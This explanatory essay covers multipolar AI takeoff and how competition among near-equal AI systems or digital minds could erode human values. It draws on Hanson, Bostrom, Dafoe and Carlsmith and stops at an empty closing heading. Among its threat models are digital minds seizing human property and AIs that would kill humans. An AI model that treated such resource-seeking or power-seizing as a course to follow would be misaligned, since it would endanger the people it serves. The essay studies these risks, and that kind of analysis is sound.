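# Multipolar AI takeoff: competition among near-equal AI systems and the loss of human values

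## What a multipolar takeoff is and which values could be lost

A multipolar AI takeoff is a transition to very advanced artificial intelligence in which several AI systems, or the companies and states that own them, hold power and none can overrule the others. Much writing on the dangers of AI instead considers a single system or owner that gets far ahead and then dictates terms. A multipolar takeoff avoids that danger, at least for a time. But if the rivals go on competing for money, computing power and territory, whatever helps them compete may spread, and things people value that don't help may dwindle. The economist Robin Hanson has long predicted something of this kind. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether he is right and how bad the result would be.

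### Takeoff, singletons and near-peers

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this debate, puts the end point at a system "capable enough to control the fate of civilization". People disagree about how long takeoff would last. A "soft" takeoff would take years or decades, and a "hard" one would be much quicker. The length affects how many powers emerge, since a slow takeoff gives those who are behind more time to catch up.

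LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. The opposite is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code that everyone followed because they had nothing to gain by breaking it. It may contain any number of people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. In Bostrom's account, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems.

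A world is multipolar when no authority stands above its most powerful actors, as with two superpowers that both have advanced AI. A world of a thousand AI companies under one effective world government would be a singleton.

Rivals are near-peers when they are close enough in capability that neither can safely ignore or defeat the other. A multipolar world is stable only while the strongest powers stay near-peers, or while the leader holds back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes one way it could end, in which a state gains a decisive advantage through superintelligence. International relations could then shift from anarchy, the scholars' word for a world of states with no authority over them, to hierarchy.

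### Several developers, several aims, many copies

People who discuss "many AIs" often conflate three situations with different consequences: several developers, several AI systems with different aims, and many copies of one system.

For the question of lost values, the variety of aims among AI systems matters more than the number of firms building them, because competition can favour some aims over others only if the aims differ to begin with. The number of firms does not determine that variety. Five companies might each build a powerful system and train it to much the same standards, under the law of one country whose government could overrule all five. A single company could end up running systems with different aims because training went differently from one model to the next or because customers adapted them.

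Software is easy to duplicate, so one developer could run a very large number of copies of its best AI system. Bostrom allowed that individuals who hold fundamentally the same values could, taken together with those values, count as one agency and so as a singleton. On that reading, a million copies working for the same outcome are one power. But copies that each want resources for themselves are rivals, even though their goals can be described in the same words.

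Copies of one AI may also develop different aims. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge contrasts one dominant AI with a fairly stable balance among many that both compete and cooperate. He also considers a population of AIs that copy themselves up to the Malthusian limit, where the available energy can support no more of them, and then undergo strong evolutionary selection. If the copies varied even slightly, a world that began with one system could end up with many systems pursuing different aims, even without new developers.

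### Value erosion

In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) called the loss of human values to competition "value erosion". He argued that a developer in a close race has a reason to cut corners on safety, because precautions take time and a rival may skip them. He then extended the argument to any human value that trades off against competitive performance, since intense competition gives decision makers an incentive to sacrifice it. In the long run, he wrote, this could spread countries, companies, autonomous AIs and other "forms of life" that lock in bad values.

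Dafoe's present-day candidates for values eroded by competition were privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. A later handbook chapter in *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022) adds an example from Facebook. In his prepared notes for an appearance before Congress, Mark Zuckerberg answered the proposal to break up the company by saying that this would strengthen Chinese companies. This is good evidence that people use competition as an argument against protecting other values, but weaker evidence that competition has already eroded those values. Dafoe claimed only that such cases "could" count as examples of that erosion.

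Value erosion is the gradual loss, through competition, of aims and traits that people care about but that do not help anyone compete. Value stripping is the limiting case, in which only the aims and traits that competition rewards remain. The terms are separate because a person can accept that competition erodes some values and still doubt that it would ever eliminate all those it does not reward.

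In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed the things people usually fear losing: consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak, the prevention of suffering, and adequate reflection on what is good. He compared them all to vacation. A very demanding employer gives staff no vacation, or just enough to keep them working, and the fear is that an economy would treat everything on the list the same way.

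Leisure is an example of a value that competition could erode. Suppose two groups of digital workers start with equal numbers and skill, but members of one group take one day in five off. Each group spends all its earnings on copying itself, so the group with leisure grows at 80% of the other's rate. By the time the group without leisure has doubled *n* times, it outnumbers the other by 2<sup>0.2*n*</sup> to one. The ratio is four to one after ten doublings and thirty-two to one after twenty-five, when the workers who take time off make up about 3% of the population.

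In this example, the group that kept its leisure has grown a millionfold but become a small part of the world, though nobody took anyone's leisure away. This result assumes that rest does not make the remaining four days more productive, that copies inherit the habit, and that no law or agreement limits how fast either group may multiply. These are strong assumptions, and much of the dispute over value erosion is about whether assumptions like them would hold.

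For other items on the list, it is uncertain even whether competition would harm or help them. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an extreme possibility raised by Bostrom, that digital minds might lose conscious experience altogether if it proved unhelpful in economic competition, much as whales lost their feet. But nobody knows whether an intelligent mind can do without consciousness. Carlsmith pointed out that any mind able to model itself and the world may be conscious, in which case competition could not remove consciousness without also removing intelligence.

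### The guard, the parent and the children

Many people understand the concern about a multipolar takeoff as a worry about jobs. Carlsmith expects that, at the limit of what technology allows, biological humans will be uncompetitive at almost every form of labour. Some people reply that everyone will still want human priests and poets, but he noted that this assumes the humans who want them will still have the power to pay.

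Yet people's values can keep their influence even if people lose their work. Carlsmith distinguished between labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When a parent hires a security guard to protect the children while they sleep, the guard supplies the labour, the parent's care for the children directs it, and the children are what is valued. This can work even if the guard doesn't love the children and the children would be no good at guarding.

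In today's economy, the three are often combined in one person, who works to look after herself. Advanced AI could separate them. Carlsmith described a world in which each human has an AI assistant that earns money, fights off threats and brings back resources for the human to spend on whatever he or she thinks is good. Humans in that world have lost every job, but their values still guide the economy. Conversely, people might keep some jobs in an economy whose direction they no longer set.

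Carlsmith called the picture alien and had doubts about its central idea, that a person's values can be transferred intact to a machine. Technical alignment is the task of making an AI pursue the intended aims, and it may carry an alignment tax, meaning extra cost or lost performance. Carlsmith distinguished this tax from a handicap that comes from the content of the values. An AI that perfectly serves an owner who refuses to lie has fewer options than one whose owner is willing to lie. Better engineering could eliminate the alignment tax without reducing this handicap, so value erosion remains an open question even for those who expect technical alignment to succeed.

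### Competition that everyone would stop, and competition that some would not

Carlsmith also distinguished between kinds of competition. Some competition is negative-sum, meaning that it leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. In an arms race, the standard example, two states fear each other and each builds weapons to counter the other's. If both end up with arsenals three times as large, neither is any safer, and both have spent money they would rather have used elsewhere. The remedy is for both states to foresee this waste and make commitments that each can trust. Carlsmith granted that this is hard, but he was fairly hopeful, because nobody in such an arms race wants the waste for its own sake.

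In other contests good values are an inherent disadvantage. A party with good values may refuse to lie, cheat and steal when its rival will, may have frail biological humans to protect, or may lose time by checking whether its strategy causes suffering when its competitor never does. The extreme case is a competitor with what Carlsmith called locust-like values, which seeks growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. Such an agent doesn't find the race a burden and would gain nothing it wants by agreeing to call it off.

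A treaty among equals can end an arms race that all sides regret, but it can do little about a party that prefers the contest to any agreement on offer. The usual proposal for such a party is to prevent it from arising or growing strong, which requires power over it rather than its consent. A singleton would have that power, and Bostrom listed the ability to steer evolution away from terrible outcomes among a singleton's advantages. He also warned that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad.

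A real rivalry can be of either sort, depending on who takes part. Dafoe's race between AI developers is negative-sum if every developer fears an accident and would slow down if the others did. If one developer truly does not care about accidents, the careful ones are at an inherent disadvantage, and appealing to shared interest will not help them.

### Farming as a precedent

Assadi argues that competition has already changed human life in a way that few people would have chosen. He uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition excludes compromises that the leading powers would have accepted at the start, and competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as elections. It covers both good and bad outcomes.

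Assadi's historical example is the rise of farming. Farming yields more food than hunting and gathering on the same land, so farming societies could support more people. As they grew, they came into conflict with foragers over land, and the farmers tended to win. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, and after thousands of years nearly everyone on Earth was a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced. The geographer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was hardly a mistake, since nobody chose it and nobody with Stone Age technology could have organised a worldwide refusal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Dafoe described the same mechanism, in which pressure from the group with the advantage eventually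 forces the others to adopt its ways or lose their resources to it.

This account of how farming spread is a plausible reading of the evidence, and Assadi claims only that. A common objection is that later technology has improved people's lives, so competition and human welfare seem to go together in the long run. Dafoe answers that welfare and liberty may have grown since the industrial revolution because machines made human workers more productive, and because states with educated, free citizens grew richer and stronger. AI could end that arrangement if it replaces human labour instead of complementing it.

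Farming changed how people lived, but farmers were still human beings who could want better food and more rest, and their descendants eventually got both. Competition among digital minds might also change what those minds want, which would make it more severe than the shift to farming. Assadi notes that even if a later generation found a way to stop competing and choose its future, competition would already have shaped the values it used to choose.

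Some writers expect competition to reshape values as it has before, while others expect it to remove most of what people care about. Others argue that good values can compete as well as any others, that competition produces cooperative and recognisable minds, or that several rival AIs are safer than one. These writers disagree about whether AI systems will stay close in capability, whether and how fast selection acts on those systems' values, whether competing developers give up safety, and whether anyone could contain the competition without sacrificing too much.

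## Hanson's view that competition will reshape values again

Hanson expects digital minds to cause another change like the spread of farming, only much faster. He first made the case in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), using the term "uploads" for what he later called emulations, or ems. An em is a software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and works as the original would. Engineers would scan the brain, model its small units and their connections, and run the model on a computer. They would not need to know how a brain produces thought, much as a programmer can move a program to a new machine without knowing how the program works.

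Hanson wrote about ems because he thought engineers might copy a brain before anyone could design a human-level mind from scratch. He could also apply ordinary economics to ems, since they start out with human skills and motives.

### How copying drives down wages

A child takes decades to become a lawyer, but a copy of an em lawyer can start work at once. The number of em lawyers can therefore grow as fast as factories can build computers to run them, as long as someone will pay for the copies and no one forbids them.

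Hanson imagines an em who practises contract law and is indifferent to being copied. She would agree to a copy if its life would be worth living, which requires a wage that covers some minimum standard of living. When wages are well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. Ems who reason this way keep making copies until the wage falls to the lowest that any of them will accept. Even if most em lawyers reject this reasoning, their wages fall too, and many lose their jobs to copies. A few willing ems are enough to drive wages down, so long as they can't conspire to keep them up.

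The lowest possible wage is a subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of keeping a worker running. For an em, that cost is mainly computer hardware, energy and cooling.

Suppose a digital worker earns $10 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Suppose also that wages fall with the square root of the number of workers, so quadrupling the workers halves the wage. The table starts with one worker and adds copies.

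| Workers | Doublings | Hourly wage | Surplus per worker | Surplus of all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $10 | $9 | $9 |
| 4 | 2 | $5 | $4 | $16 |
| 25 | 4.6 | $2 | $1 | $25 |
| 100 | 6.6 | $1 | $0 | $0 |

A hundredfold increase in the workforce, or about 6.6 doublings, removes the whole surplus. If the workforce doubled every month, this would take less than seven months. After the hundredfold increase, the workers together earn ten times as much as at the start, but all of it pays for running them.

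The workers' combined surplus is largest when there are 25 workers. A family of copies that controlled the whole trade would do best to stop at that number, and Hanson noted that some families might centralise their decisions about copying to control prices. A rival family that kept copying would end that control.

The square-root rule assumes that everything else the economy uses, such as factories and land, stays the same. If this other capital quadrupled, a hundred times as many workers would still earn $2 an hour, and the surplus would vanish only with four hundred times as many. Growth delays the fall in wages but doesn't prevent it if copying can outpace growth. Hanson says that wealth per head falls if the em population grows faster than total wealth. Over the last few centuries, human economies have instead grown faster than populations.

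### Selection for minds that accept copying

Falling wages also change who is in the workforce. Suppose it starts with 100 workers, some of whom refuse to make copies that would earn less than $5 an hour. They stop copying when the workforce reaches 400. By the time it reaches 10,000 and the wage has dropped to $1, they and their copies make up at most 4% of it. Nearly everyone now comes from a lineage that accepts very low wages, even though no worker has changed her mind about what makes life worth living.

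Hanson granted that few people who would make productive ems would work at subsistence wages today. But he expected the values of "the few initial uploads with the most extreme values" to dominate soon. Copies inherit values much more reliably than children do, and investors would speed up the process by lending to capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because they are the most likely to repay.

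Hanson argued that, in the long run, selection favours the lineage that earns the highest return on its investments, including investments in skills and leisure, so he did not expect ems to become as poor as possible. Ems who copied themselves just because they liked the company would multiply at first but later lose out. Ems would still rest when it improved their work enough to be worthwhile, but they would give up "frills" that did not. He also expected attitudes to death to change, because an em who thinks of the end of a short-lived copy as something like forgetting a drunken party can take profitable risks that other ems would refuse.

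### The race to colonise space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson applied selection to space colonisation, a case without wages or ems. He wanted to know what astronomers searching for alien civilisations should expect to find. Nobody knows what advanced colonists would want, so he asked how they would behave after a very long race if they had started with varied aims.

In Hanson's model, colonists travel in "seeds" to "oases" such as stars. A colony grows at its oasis, then spends its resources on launching more seeds. Faster and tougher seeds take more resources to build, and many seeds don't survive the trip. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever lands at one first keeps it.

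The important quantity is the average number of seeds from one oasis that survive the journey to the next. In simplified form it is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*),

where *R* is the resources the colony has at launch, *C* is the cost of each seed and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. Suppose *G* is 3 at the front of the wave. Colonists there could launch earlier or fly further, let *G* drop to 2, and pull ahead while still growing in number. Their descendants would become the new front, where the same option would be open to others. This stops only when *G* reaches 1. At that point the front moves at the fastest speed it can sustain, and on average one seed from each oasis survives. If an oasis can launch a million seeds, 999,999 of them die.

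A colony that spent its resources on anything other than launching seeds would launch fewer of them, or launch them later, and fall behind. The first colonists' values therefore make no difference to how those at the front eventually behave. Hanson expected few colonists and vast unused resources far behind the front.

The result depends on selection acting over many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that colonists in Hanson's model travel short distances between settlements, so there are many generations. If colonists instead travel very long distances in a single trip, there are few generations and competition may lead to different strategies. Hanson (2008) also wrote that the character of future colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

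The outcome also depends on how much faster a colonist can expand by caring only about expansion. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) compares two neighbouring civilisations, the Eudaimonians, who fill star systems with people leading happy lives, and the Locusts, who want only to expand as fast as possible. If burning all available resources makes the Locusts only slightly faster, the Eudaimonians could still settle a large share of the stars.

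### Why Hanson thinks the present is an exception

Many people now earn far more than subsistence and have fewer children than they could support. In his 2009 essay "This is the Dream Time", Hanson treated this as a brief departure from the normal condition of living things. In the main argument, quoted in a later post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he said that our distant descendants will live much as our distant ancestors did, in fragmented worlds with slow growth, incomes near subsistence and behaviour close to adaptive, meaning that it helps them leave descendants. People in rich countries now have a cushion of wealth, so "we can live happily and long even while acting on crazy beliefs".

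One reason to think this can't last is that growth has physical limits. An economy that doubled every fifteen years for ten thousand years would grow by a factor of about 10<sup>200</sup>, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Once the economy grows more slowly than the population can, wealth per head can start to drop. A second reason is that some groups already have large families. Hanson's example in 1994 was the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who had averaged nine children per family for a century. Such a group would multiply about 400-fold in four generations if every child stayed and had as many children.

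But many children leave such groups, and those who stay may come to want smaller families. Hanson replied that people's readiness to adopt outside values can be inherited, so lineages that resist outside influence should eventually win. This is plausible over a very long time, but it doesn't help much in predicting the next century. He also acknowledged that people might deliberately change the outcome. *The Delusional Future of Free Association*, an article in the magazine First Things, quotes him suggesting that history may have depended on a few crucial choices about coordination in our era.

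### What survives in *The Age of Em*

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an em society in detail, down to its romances and swear words. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, Hanson modestly expected the analysis to give useful insight into at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold.

In the book, most ems are copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs. They are very able and love their work, but they work at least half their waking hours and earn barely enough to exist. They also have friends and lovers, feel pride and shame, and have personalities close to the normal human range. Employers often copy whole teams, whose members work, socialise and retire together. Their virtual surroundings are beautiful and free of hunger and disease.

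In Hanson's scenario, much of human nature, including personality and love, survives because nobody understands brains well enough to remove the parts that don't earn money without damaging the ability to work. When a reader suggested that engineers would delete self-awareness, Hanson answered that we know of no such part that "you can cut out and leave the rest working fine".

Alexander described a stranger form that leisure could take. A firm gives one em a holiday every day, makes a thousand copies of it each morning, works the copies for twenty-four hours and then deletes them. Each copy remembers a life of constant holidays and might sincerely report having plenty of time off, even though about 99.9% of the firm's ems are working at any moment.

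The economist Bryan Caplan doubted that em society would be so recognisable. In a 2016 review on Econlib, he asked why employers wouldn't mainly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and serve without complaint. Hanson often reasons that ems will behave as humans typically do because they are copies of humans. Caplan replied that a tiny, hand-picked sample needn't behave like typical humans, so he expected roughly the opposite of most of Hanson's details.

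Caplan's objection to Hanson's portrait of ems is strong, but it makes the prediction about values bleaker, because Caplan's docile ems would keep even less of ordinary human life than Hanson's. Competition probably wouldn't favor docility everywhere, though, since some jobs need workers who argue, take risks or bargain hard.

Alexander attacked the assumption that em minds would stay largely intact. Hanson allows for small "tweaks", such as suppressing sexual desire. Alexander argued that brain science would advance very quickly because researchers could run controlled trials on thousands of identical copies and restore any that went wrong. Employers could then give every worker the equivalent of a stimulant without the side effects, and raise the dose whenever a worker's mind wandered. If employers also controlled the brain's reward centres, they could have workers who never thought, or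 wanted to think, about anything except the task.

Alexander saw almost no interesting difference between such a world and what he called the Ascended Economy, an idea he drew from the writer Nick Land. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a design algorithm and its chief executive with a business-running program. Banks run by algorithms replace its shareholders, and its batteries go into trucks that supply other automated companies. Each change makes the firm more profitable, but eventually the whole economy grows without benefiting anyone. Bostrom has reached a similarly dark conclusion from the same mechanism.

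Alexander's objection is the more damaging of the two, because Hanson's ems keep their human traits only as long as engineers don't know how to remove them. Hanson himself wrote in 1994 about experimenting on copies from identical starting points, although he suspected that ordinary human variety would make this unnecessary. It is unknown whether a mind that thinks only about work would do better work.

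### What happens to ordinary humans

Hanson expects biological humans to live as comfortable retirees on their investments in the em economy. Caplan therefore objected to the claim that humans would be "marginalized". He wrote that we wouldn't call foragers marginalized if they owned 90% of the industrial world's wealth, even if none of them ever ran a company.

Caplan then argued that Hanson's own assumptions make this wealth insecure. Ems run so fast that they live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, Caplan put the chance at around 40% per human year, which implies about a hundred generations. Hanson answers in the book that ems would rely on the same laws and financial institutions as humans, so expropriation would threaten their own security. Caplan doesn't expect a seizure either, but his reason is that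 employers would have selected docile ems.

Ownership may also give humans less influence than it seems to. A reader of Caplan's review thought humans would control ems from the start. Hanson replied by comparing humans to stockholders, who have limited control over the firms they own. If that comparison is right, humans could stay rich even after their values stopped shaping the economy.

### How far the argument applies to other AI

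Hanson expected ems to come before human-level AI. Alexander thought this order unlikely, because engineers usually build something new before they understand its biological counterpart. For example, they made cars by studying engines, without first making artificial muscle. AI has advanced by training programs on data, and nobody has emulated a human brain. In 1994 Hanson warned that many of his conclusions might no longer hold once human-level AI arrived at a competitive price.

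The wage mechanism applies to any software that can do a human's job. Such software is just as cheap to copy, and competition between suppliers can push the price of its work down towards the cost of running it.

Selection for willingness to be copied works differently when a company owns the AI system. Hanson's lawyer decides whether to make a copy, which is why the ems who demand least come to dominate. A company can copy its AI system without asking and will choose whichever version earns the most. Selection then affects the system's values only where they influence what customers buy or what developers keep. The situation would be much closer to Hanson's if AI systems owned money and paid for their own copies.

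The prediction that love and personality will survive is the hardest to transfer from ems to AI. Ems inherit these traits from the human brains they copy, whereas developers can change an AI's traits through training. Hanson still expects AIs to resemble us, because developers will design them to fill social roles now shaped around humans. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that developers will train AIs to fit into a human economy to the claim that the AIs' values will be relevantly like ours. The colonisation model carries over to AI unchanged, because it doesn't depend on what sort of minds the colonists have.

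### AIs as descendants

Hanson doesn't think any of this calls for stopping the transition. In 1994 he advised governments to do no more than tax ems, and to let them live and trade under the same institutions as everyone else. In *The Age of Em* he asked readers who dislike the em world to look at it first from its residents' point of view, since they mostly enjoy their lives.

Alexander admired Hanson for describing a future that would upset even people who say they welcome any change in values. He argued that such people usually picture values slightly more progressive than their own. He conceded that a world of people happy to work eighteen hours a day is hard to fault on utilitarian grounds. But he pointed out that *Brave New World* also has full employment and enough to eat, and he saw no reason why someone who knows her values are arbitrary should stop defending them.

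Hanson is tolerant because he counts AIs as our descendants. In his blog post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals living alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He defines a descendant as anything that inherits features from an earlier thing and tends to pass them on, with or without DNA. Students can be a teacher's descendants in this sense, and AIs are already absorbing as much of human culture as they can. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit a lot from us and seem likely to spread widely.

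Several readers of the post replied that people care about their children because of particular relationships and shared human experience, and that applying the same word to AIs doesn't transfer the feeling. This seems right, though it doesn't settle the question. Under Hanson's definition, AIs are descendants in one technical sense, but he needs a further argument that this is the sense people should care about.

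Hanson reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). He had argued with Yudkowsky for years, mostly about how suddenly one AI could pull ahead. In Hanson's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful, that most of the things it might want would lead it to kill us, and that its own life would probably contain little joy or value. Hanson objects that the same argument would condemn any future generation that differs from us and surpasses us, since our human descendants will also change through selection and training of a kind.

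Hanson anticipates the reply that AIs will change faster. He answers that human culture also changes values quickly, and he sees no reason to measure change in calendar years rather than by how much the creatures involved have lived through. He also doubts that happiness is rare among possible minds, that we can learn nothing from training about later behaviour, and that all our influence must come at the start. People might instead spend a long period reacting to what AIs do and rewarding the behaviour they like.

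Hanson's comparison of AIs to human descendants is more convincing about the slow loss of values than about violence. Grandchildren with unfamiliar values normally wait to inherit their grandparents' property, and few kill to get it sooner. Carlsmith argues that Hanson too readily assumes that laws protecting humans will still hold when AIs have most of the hard power.

In his main reply, written before the 2025 review, Carlsmith grants that human values would drift a long way even without AI. If they would drift so far that we would find the result worthless even after full reflection, he says, anyone who wants the future to have value has a reason to exert more control over human drift as well, rather than to accept AI drift.

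Hanson likes to ask whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because nearly any creature is glad to have the values it has. Even a future population devoted to causing suffering would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He would rather ask whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad that they didn't make us more like them. Perhaps Aristotle would come to agree that slavery is wrong if someone explained why. But Hanson holds that values have changed mainly through competition and chance, with reason playing little part, so he can't offer that reassurance. Carlsmith is still uneasy about controlling what later generations value, and he credits Hanson with noticing a real danger there.

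### Too little selection

Hanson also finds human drift alarming, but for a different reason. He said on The Jim Rutt Show podcast that the world had hundreds of thousands of small peasant cultures a few centuries ago. They lived close to subsistence, and those that adopted harmful customs soon suffered famine, disease or invasion. Today there are only a few large cultures, which are rich and mostly at peace, so they seldom fail. Even so, their deepest values change quickly. Hanson uses "drift" to mean change guided by neither selection nor an inherited programme, and he compares it to genetic mutation with nothing to remove the errors.

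Hanson's evidence comes mostly from companies. Managers can dismiss almost anyone and could make a fortune by fixing a bad corporate culture, yet most attempts fail. Industries improve largely because better firms replace worse ones. Hanson admits that nations may not work like firms. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he writes that our civilisation will probably fall and give way to others, perhaps built by descendants of today's Amish and Haredim, two religious groups with large families. Elsewhere on his blog, he warns that civilisations may go on rising and falling unless people find something other than mass death and fragmentation to drive adaptation.

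Hanson is very tolerant of strange AIs and very worried about modern human culture. These attitudes are consistent if he judges a lineage by whether it lasts and spreads, since AIs may do that very well and a rich society with few children may not. Someone who cares most about leisure, or about looking after people who can't compete, has less reason to accept that standard. To them, a period of weak selection could be the best chance yet for what they value.

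## The view that unchecked competition removes what people care about

Hanson's economics can also support a much more pessimistic forecast. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) used it to argue against the belief that evolution keeps producing better forms of life. Life on Earth began without minds and now includes creatures that reason and make music, but that progress may be partly luck. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, anyone able to study the question would still live on a planet where it survived, and would see a history of uninterrupted progress. Even if the progress was not luck, the conditions that caused it may not last.

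Bostrom claimed that nobody has good grounds for confidence that competition won't destroy what people value. He described two futures in which it does, but he did not predict that it will.

### Minds that outsource themselves and minds that only work

Both futures start with ems, which Bostrom called uploads. In the first, engineers learn to isolate parts of a mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together better, so they are more profitable. An upload can rent an arithmetic module to do her accounts instead of keeping the skill herself. Later she rents a language module to put her thoughts into words, and then an "executive" module that reads her goals and manages her life. Some uploads would rather do their own thinking, but they work less efficiently than those who outsource it, and over time they are outcompeted.

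Eventually there may be nobody left to do the outsourcing. The economy would consist of modules and vast networks of modules, some far more intelligent than any person. Bostrom compared them to corporations and states, which are complex and powerful but which most people assume feel nothing beyond what the people in them feel. If no module or network were conscious, this would be an "uninhabited society". Bostrom thought a mind on silicon could matter just as much as a biological one, so he saw the catastrophe in the machines having no welfare rather than in their having replaced biological humans.

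In the second future, workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy jokes, sex, sport and friendship partly because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but those tastes may not keep helping. The most competitive way to live might be constant drudgery aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Play and art might survive as display. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can bear, so it is a reliable sign of health to peahens, and a person's wit or generosity may work in the same way. Bostrom doubted that this would preserve much of what people value. A lot of display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need because they copy themselves. Display may also become unnecessary if future auditors can inspect a mind directly, just as lenders already trust bank statements more than designer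 suits. And some displays have little value in themselves, such as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

Bostrom repeated the point about auditing in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading-group discussion of the book, one participant asked why men don't already court women with an app that certifies their wealth and fitness. Others answered that the first man to try it would look odd, and that people tend to signal the same quality in several ways. Display may therefore be harder to replace with auditing than Bostrom supposed, at least among minds that still care how others see them.

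### Two ways to lose, and why Bostrom wanted a singleton

Bostrom called agents "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing, if they are conscious and do some things for their own sake. Their rivals are fitness-maximisers, who do whatever leaves the most copies of themselves. The eudaemonic agents might lose all their resources and die out. Or they might keep their resources and even their numbers, while the fitness-maximisers multiply and take nearly all the remaining space, sunlight and matter.

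Bostrom thought the second outcome would still be a disaster, because those resources could have supported good lives. Someone who mainly wants today's people and their descendants to live well could accept it, but someone who wants the universe to contain as much good as possible would regard it as an almost total loss.

One remedy is to stop fitness-maximisers from arising. Error-checking could prevent copying mistakes, but minds also change as they learn, grow up and combine with others. Preventing all of these changes might require a society that bans experiments altogether. Bostrom also assumed that some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if they could, in which case the first generation of uploads would already include fitness-maximisers.

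His preferred remedy was to change which traits give a competitive advantage. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their own functions. It wouldn't need to eliminate every fitness-maximiser, since many would be harmless and some useful, as other species are to humans today.

People who value good lives can spend their own money on them, but Bostrom gave three reasons why a subsidy might still be needed. Powerful fitness-maximisers might steal from everyone else, openly or by lobbying for unfair laws. Eudaemonic agents might slowly change their values, or have descendants who don't share them. And a million people might all want good lives to exist in the far future, yet each leave it to the others to pay.

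The argument for a singleton is that a country that adopted the subsidy alone would fall behind. Suppose two countries start out equal, and the subsidy cuts one country's growth from 5% a year to 4%. After a century the other country's economy is 2.6 times as large, and after five centuries it is about 120 times as large. Selection would then act between countries instead of within them. Leaders who foresaw this might drop the subsidy long before their country fell behind. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it could keep the subsidy forever, though Bostrom granted that an oppressive singleton might last just as long.

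This conclusion holds only if the subsidy reduces growth, the difference lasts, and the larger country can use its size against the smaller one. A small country could keep its way of life beside a much larger one if conquering it would take enormous resources. Bostrom noted that a war between the two kinds of agent need not wipe out the eudaemonic ones, because each side would include both kinds. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, eudaemonic members of the winning side would be safe. But he pointed out that such an alliance would itself be a singleton, formed in a more dangerous way.

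### A rich society with nobody in it

Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* considers a world shared by several AI systems or their owners. In that world, as in Hanson's account, wages fall to roughly the cost of running a machine substitute, and owners of capital receive all the income. *Superintelligence 18*, a later instalment of the reading group, summarises the chapter as saying that most biological humans might be idle and live on meagre savings, unable to afford the remarkable medicines around them. The group's organiser thought this unlikely and, like Hanson, expected humans to live well on their investments if most of their capital was safe from theft and their population did not grow too quickly.

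In the book Bostrom was less sure that a life of work would be joyless. Happiness might make workers more productive, employers might select minds that like their jobs, and digital workers need never be injured. But he also thought, as Caplan later did, that firms might select workers who are content to be treated much like slaves.

Bostrom's book leaves open the possibility that no one in this economy is conscious. He called this outcome "a Disneyland without children", because it would have economic miracles but nobody there to benefit from them.

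Competition could select against consciousness only if an unconscious mind could do the same work and being conscious were a disadvantage. The disadvantage could be very small. Suppose conscious and unconscious minds start in equal numbers and copy themselves every month, and the conscious minds multiply 1% less each time. After 38 years, they make up only 1% of the population.

Nobody knows whether keeping conscious, human-like minds would make an economy 1% less efficient, make no difference or make it more efficient. Bostrom worried that human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, and that engineers who can copy modules and link them at high speed may find better ones. But he conceded that a mind's modules might have to fit each other so closely that whole, roughly human-sized minds would remain the most efficient arrangement. Carlsmith suggests that any mind able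 to model itself may be conscious. If so, an efficient unconscious economy might be impossible.

An uninhabited society could also come about even if consciousness required no extra resources. The first AI systems able to replace people might happen to lack consciousness. They could take over the economy because they are cheap and fast, and consciousness would disappear along with the people who had it. This route seems more plausible than the first because it requires no competition between conscious and unconscious versions of the same mind. Neither Bostrom's paper nor his book shows that either route is likely.

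### Competition among people with ordinary motives

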